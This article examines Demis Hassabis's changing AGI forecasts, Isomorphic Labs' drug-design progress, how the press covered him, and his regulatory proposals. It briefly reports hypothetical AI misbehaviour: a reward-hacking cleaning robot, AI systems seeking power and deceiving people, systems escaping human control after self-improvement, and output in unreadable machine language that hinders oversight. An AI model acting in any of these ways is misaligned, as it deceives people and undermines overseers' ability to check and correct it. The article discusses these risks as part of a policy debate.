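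Knowing a protein's shape solves only a small part of the problem, however. Ash Jogalekar, a medicinal chemist, told Prospect that the shape doesn't reveal how tightly a drug will bind, and that moving a single amino acid in the binding site can drastically change how tightly it binds. Nor does knowing the shape prevent researchers from choosing the wrong protein to target, or a drug from having an unexpected harmful effect. Derek Lowe, a veteran of several drug companies, said these are the main reasons that about 85–90% of drugs fail in clinical trials.

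Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis set up to build on AlphaFold, is trying to fill some of these gaps. It worked with DeepMind on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Its newer system, IsoDDE, estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. According to a February 2026 company report, described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), IsoDDE correctly placed a small molecule in about half of the hardest cases, double AlphaFold 3's rate. Its lead was smaller on more familiar structures.

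Isomorphic raised $600m in March 2025, $2.1bn in May 2026 and $5bn on 17 November 2026. The 2026 rounds were the two largest in biotechnology that year, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026). Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have signed research deals with the company.

The drugs are behind schedule. Hassabis said in 2025 that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). When the company announced its $5bn funding round, six weeks before the new deadline, it had still not put a drug candidate into trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results"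 (from before any testing on people) in cancer and immune disease, but published no data with the announcement. It did not say which drug it would test first, or when.

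## What has Hassabis told the Guardian about when AGI will arrive and what could go wrong?

Hassabis told the Observer in 2016 that AGI was "still decades away". By 2025 he was telling the Guardian it was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years. He first warned about badly designed systems, and has since added misuse, lost jobs and a race between companies. The Observer also reported two safeguards in 2016, a ban on military use and an ethics board. Google has since dropped the ban, and the board reportedly met only once. The Guardian's interviewers raised most of the dangers but seldom challenged his answers.

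### The Observer profile, February 2016

In Clemency Burton-Hill's profile, published a few weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Hassabis gave two reasons for caution along with his forecast. One was that people might specify an AI's goals badly. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it picks up could tip over a bin to collect more, which its owner would not want. The other was that an AI's behaviour depends on the values of the people who design it.

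In its headline, the Guardian called Hassabis a "superhero" and a "genius" but also asked whether he could keep AI in check. The profile's most concrete answers were the ban on military use and the internal ethics board.

### The interview on AI risk, October 2023

Dan Milmo interviewed Hassabis for the Guardian shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which Hassabis was due to attend. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) opened with Hassabis's warning that the world could not afford to delay. Hassabis had signed a statement that May ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told the Guardian that current systems posed no such risk, but that "the next few generations" might once they could plan and remember.

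Copies of the article differ on Hassabis's forecast. In one, he says the world is a long time away from AGI. In the extract in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he says it is a long time away from "god-like" AI. AGI only has to match people, so these are different forecasts. The Guardian may have edited the sentence after publication. In both versions, "a long time away" is a paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of when he expected AGI.

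The article mentioned two other people who wanted an international panel on AI: Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis's DeepMind co-founder. It noted that some people thought the existential fears were overplayed, but it quoted none of them. It did not discuss whether strict rules might suit a large company like Google. Several Slashdot readers did, arguing that big companies wanted to hinder smaller ones. Another reader replied that a company's ulterior motive would not make the risk less real.

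### The long interview, August 2025

Hassabis told the Guardian's Steve Rose that AGI might come gradually, "maybe in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that". He predicted "radical abundance", with medical advances, nuclear fusion and eventually travel to the stars, provided people managed the technology safely and shared the gains fairly. Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025) reprints the interview.

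Rose called Hassabis both "a booster for AI and an apologist for it" and wondered whether he was too close to his own technology. He also raised the electricity and water that data centres use, writing that "we may not have a planet left" by the time AI solved fusion. Hassabis replied, without giving figures, that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh its energy use.

Rose asked whether people who no longer need to work would surrender their economic power to whoever controls the AI. Hassabis agreed that this was one of the biggest problems to solve but did not offer a solution. He said that sharing the gains was "more of a political question" and that the world needed economists and philosophers to think about it.

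Hassabis also said that he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and made more tools like AlphaFold before releasing it to the public. Rose did not ask why, in that case, DeepMind was now building AI into so many of Google's products, though Hassabis described DeepMind as "the engine room of Google". Rose quoted only Hassabis.

### From "decades" to two or three years

Hassabis says he has always defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he accused others of weakening the definition, sometimes to raise money. He also proposed a demanding test of whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala describes a version in which researchers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911,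 four years before Einstein completed the theory. Passing would require an AI to think of an idea worth proving, rather than just prove an existing one, and Hassabis said in 2025 that AI could not yet think of such ideas.

Hassabis's forecasts have changed a great deal. But when the host of the 20VC podcast asked him in April 2026 whether AGI was closer than he had once expected, he replied, "Not really", according to a transcript on Versolexis. He said that he and Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about 20 years, and that they were "pretty much on track". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* repeated this without checking it against his earlier statements.

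Hassabis now says DeepMind had 2030 in mind all along, based on a 20-year forecast made in 2010. But in 2016 he told the Observer that AGI was "decades" away, which normally means at least 20 years, and so 2036 or later. He may have been speaking loosely, or been more cautious in public than within DeepMind. The early forecast may also have been mainly Legg's, since Hassabis credits Legg with the blog posts that set it out.

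His 2025 statements don't quite fit the 20-year forecast either. He told Wired that DeepMind was "pretty much dead on track", but put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at "maybe 50%". On those odds, there was about an even chance that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

Hassabis became more definite in 2026, when he put AGI at about 2030, plus or minus a year, in a conversation at Stanford University published by McDowell (2026). He also said he had begun to feel that several technologies were coming together sooner than he had expected, and that AI agents had become "genuinely useful" in people's work. He criticised other AI leaders for being "way too certain". Those leaders were talking about AI's effects as well as its timing, but his own margin of one year is very narrow for something nobody has built.

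Hassabis gave his latest forecast in a Wall Street Journal profile in October 2026, saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That is hard to reconcile with his "Not really" six months earlier.

| Date | Where Hassabis said it | Forecast | Implied date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | The Observer | "Still decades away" | 2036 or later |
| April 2025 | TIME | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
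| August 2025 | The Guardian | Five to ten years, "possibly the lower end" | 2030–2035, perhaps nearer 2030 |
| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| Published June 2026 | Stanford University | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The midpoint of Hassabis's predicted range for AGI's arrival moved from early 2033 to spring 2029 in the 14 months after the Guardian interview. His view probably changed less than that, because he had already favoured the lower end of the earlier range.

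The cause of the October revision is less clear. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the new forecast, suggests that progress at Isomorphic Labs was one reason. Its evidence is a funding round, plans for clinical trials and better predictions of how molecules bind to proteins. This is not very convincing, because success at designing drugs is little evidence that a system can do everything a human mind can.

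In April Hassabis had said that AI still could not keep learning after training, planned poorly over long periods, and could fail at elementary tasks when someone reworded a question. He also put the odds at about 50/50 that AGI would need further breakthroughs as well as larger versions of existing models. A forecast of two to three years therefore assumes either that researchers will make those breakthroughs very soon or that AGI won't need them. PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* had already called him "perhaps all too optimistic" when his forecast was five to ten years.

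### What Hassabis thinks could go wrong

In his recent interviews, Hassabis usually begins with misuse. An AI that can search for medicines can also search for poisons, so he wants to give scientists access to powerful systems while keeping out criminals and hostile states. He called this "a really hard conundrum" in TIME. This is harder because, as he also pointed out, anyone can download models nearly as good as the best.

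His other main worry is that as AI systems become more autonomous and start to improve themselves, people may no longer be able to understand or control them. This develops his 2016 worry about badly specified goals, because a mistake in a system's goals matters much more if nobody can correct it. In 2023 he told the Guardian that planning and memory could make later systems risky, and in 2026 he listed both among the abilities that needed work before AGI. If he is right on both counts, some of the research needed for AGI could also make AI systems more dangerous.

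Perrigo asked whether AI systems would seek power and deceive people by default, or whether that was a remote possibility. Hassabis said the risk was unknown, and he took the disagreement among leading researchers to mean that nobody knew enough to put a number on it. He still took the risk seriously, because it might be too late to deal with the problem after it appeared.

Hassabis is more hopeful about jobs, at least in the short term. He expects AI to take over dull work and create better jobs, as earlier technologies did, but he thinks AGI will be a much larger change. He told the Guardian it would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". He has repeated the comparison since, and at Stanford he multiplied the two figures to get a hundredfold effect. He has not said what he is measuring, so the figures are better read as emphasis than as an estimate.

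Hassabis's ideas for sharing the gains are still undeveloped. He told TIME that he had not spent much time on them, although he probably should. A year later he suggested on the podcast that pension funds and national investment funds could buy shares in AI companies. That would spread some profits, but it would not address Rose's question about power, since a small shareholder has little say in how a company uses its technology.

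By 2026 Hassabis was also worried about competition between AI companies, which he compared to a prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two companies might both prefer to spend six months testing their models, but if only one does, it loses customers. Each has a reason to skip the tests, even though neither wants a disaster. Hassabis said at Stanford that rivalry between the United States and China added a second race to the one between companies.

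### Do his remedies fit together?

In 2023 Hassabis told the Guardian that AI oversight should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. He wanted to add an international AI safety laboratory modelled on Cern, the particle physics centre, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Models might have to pass 1,000 or even 10,000 tests to earn a Kitemark, the British quality mark.

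He still favoured an international inspectorate in April 2026. It would set tests for dangerous traits such as deception, and government safety institutes would help run them. He also wanted to discourage AI systems from producing output in machine language that people can't read, because that would make the systems harder to check.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he would have preferred from the start for the best scientists to build AGI together in a laboratory like Cern. He thought this might have delayed AGI by ten years, but that society could have had specialised tools like AlphaFold in the meantime. He said the commercial success of chatbots ended that possibility.

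In July 2026 he proposed a different kind of body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, collects its fees from them and answers to a government agency. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the United States would lead the new body, which would examine the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the AI industry would pay for the body, which would employ technical experts and work under US government oversight.

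That September he backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala notes that this is in tension with a warning he reportedly gave in Dublin a week earlier, that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards.

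The October remark can be reconciled with the July proposal. Hassabis complained at Stanford that regulation moves too slowly, so that rules written two years earlier would already be "ancient history". A body of experts could update its tests much faster than a legislature could amend a law. He may therefore oppose hastily written, detailed laws without opposing oversight itself.

According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis thinks that laws written before people understand the technology will almost certainly be wrong. This is hard to reconcile with his timeline, because if AGI is two or three years away, waiting for that understanding could use up most of the time left. He has also said that leading scientists would not agree today on a short list of checks, so any body set up before AGI would have to start work while the science was still unsettled.

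Hassabis's support for a slowdown is in tension with his own argument about the prisoner's dilemma. If each company gains by defecting, a voluntary slowdown will probably not last, so somebody must be able to enforce it. Enforcement would require legal powers that governments would have to create soon.

The move from an international body to an American one also needs explaining, because Hassabis said in April that standards had to be international since AI systems cross borders. A US-led body might be quicker to set up, and other countries could adopt its tests, but it could not by itself bind Chinese companies. Its independence would also be a problem, since the companies it examined would pay for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the success of a regulator like FINRA would depend on such design choices.

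### What happened to the 2016 safeguards

Perrigo wrote in April 2025 that the pledge against military use that Hassabis had obtained from Google "is no more", and that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the US and Israeli militaries.

When Perrigo asked if he had compromised to keep working towards AGI, Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that DeepMind had a duty to help with cyber defence and protect against biological threats. He added that similar technology was now widely available anyway.

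These are serious reasons for changing the policy, but Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed about our principles" is misleading. He described the principle as requiring the benefits to substantially outweigh the harms. That test allows military work that a ban would rule out, as long as Google judges the benefits large enough. His examples also covered only part of the business he was defending, since armies can use general AI services for much more than cyber defence.

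The ethics board had a secret membership and only one reported meeting, and it achieved little that outsiders could see. Both safeguards were private arrangements with Google, and nobody outside the company could enforce them. DeepMind also depended on Google for computing power, which Perrigo thought gave Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit.

### Did the profiles admire more than they questioned?

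The admiration is clear in the Observer's "superhero" headline and in Rose's description of Hassabis as "arguably" one of the most important people in the world. Rose also wrote at length about his chess, his childhood and his Nobel Prize. In writing that DeepMind had "solved" the structures of more than 200 million proteins, Rose repeated the Guardian's earlier overstatement about AlphaFold's predictions.

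But Rose's interview did include criticism. He said Hassabis was driving the AI revolution "if not necessarily steering" it, doubted how much the public wanted Google's AI products, and raised the issues of energy, copyright, misinformation and unemployment. The interview's weakness was that Hassabis could answer with a prediction or leave the problem to economists, and Rose would usually move on to another subject.

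Perrigo questioned Hassabis more persistently in an interview for TIME. When Hassabis said that abundant energy would reduce inequality, Perrigo replied that this did not address the question, because people could still amass wealth and land would still be scarce. Hassabis then conceded that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with that. Perrigo also raised a criticism by Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, that AI assistants would need access to almost everything about a person's life.

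The Guardian's most serious omission is the military pledge. The Observer reported the ban in 2016, and TIME had reported its end less than four months before Rose's interview appeared. The text of the interview reprinted by Fanatical Futurist mentions neither the ban nor Google's military customers.
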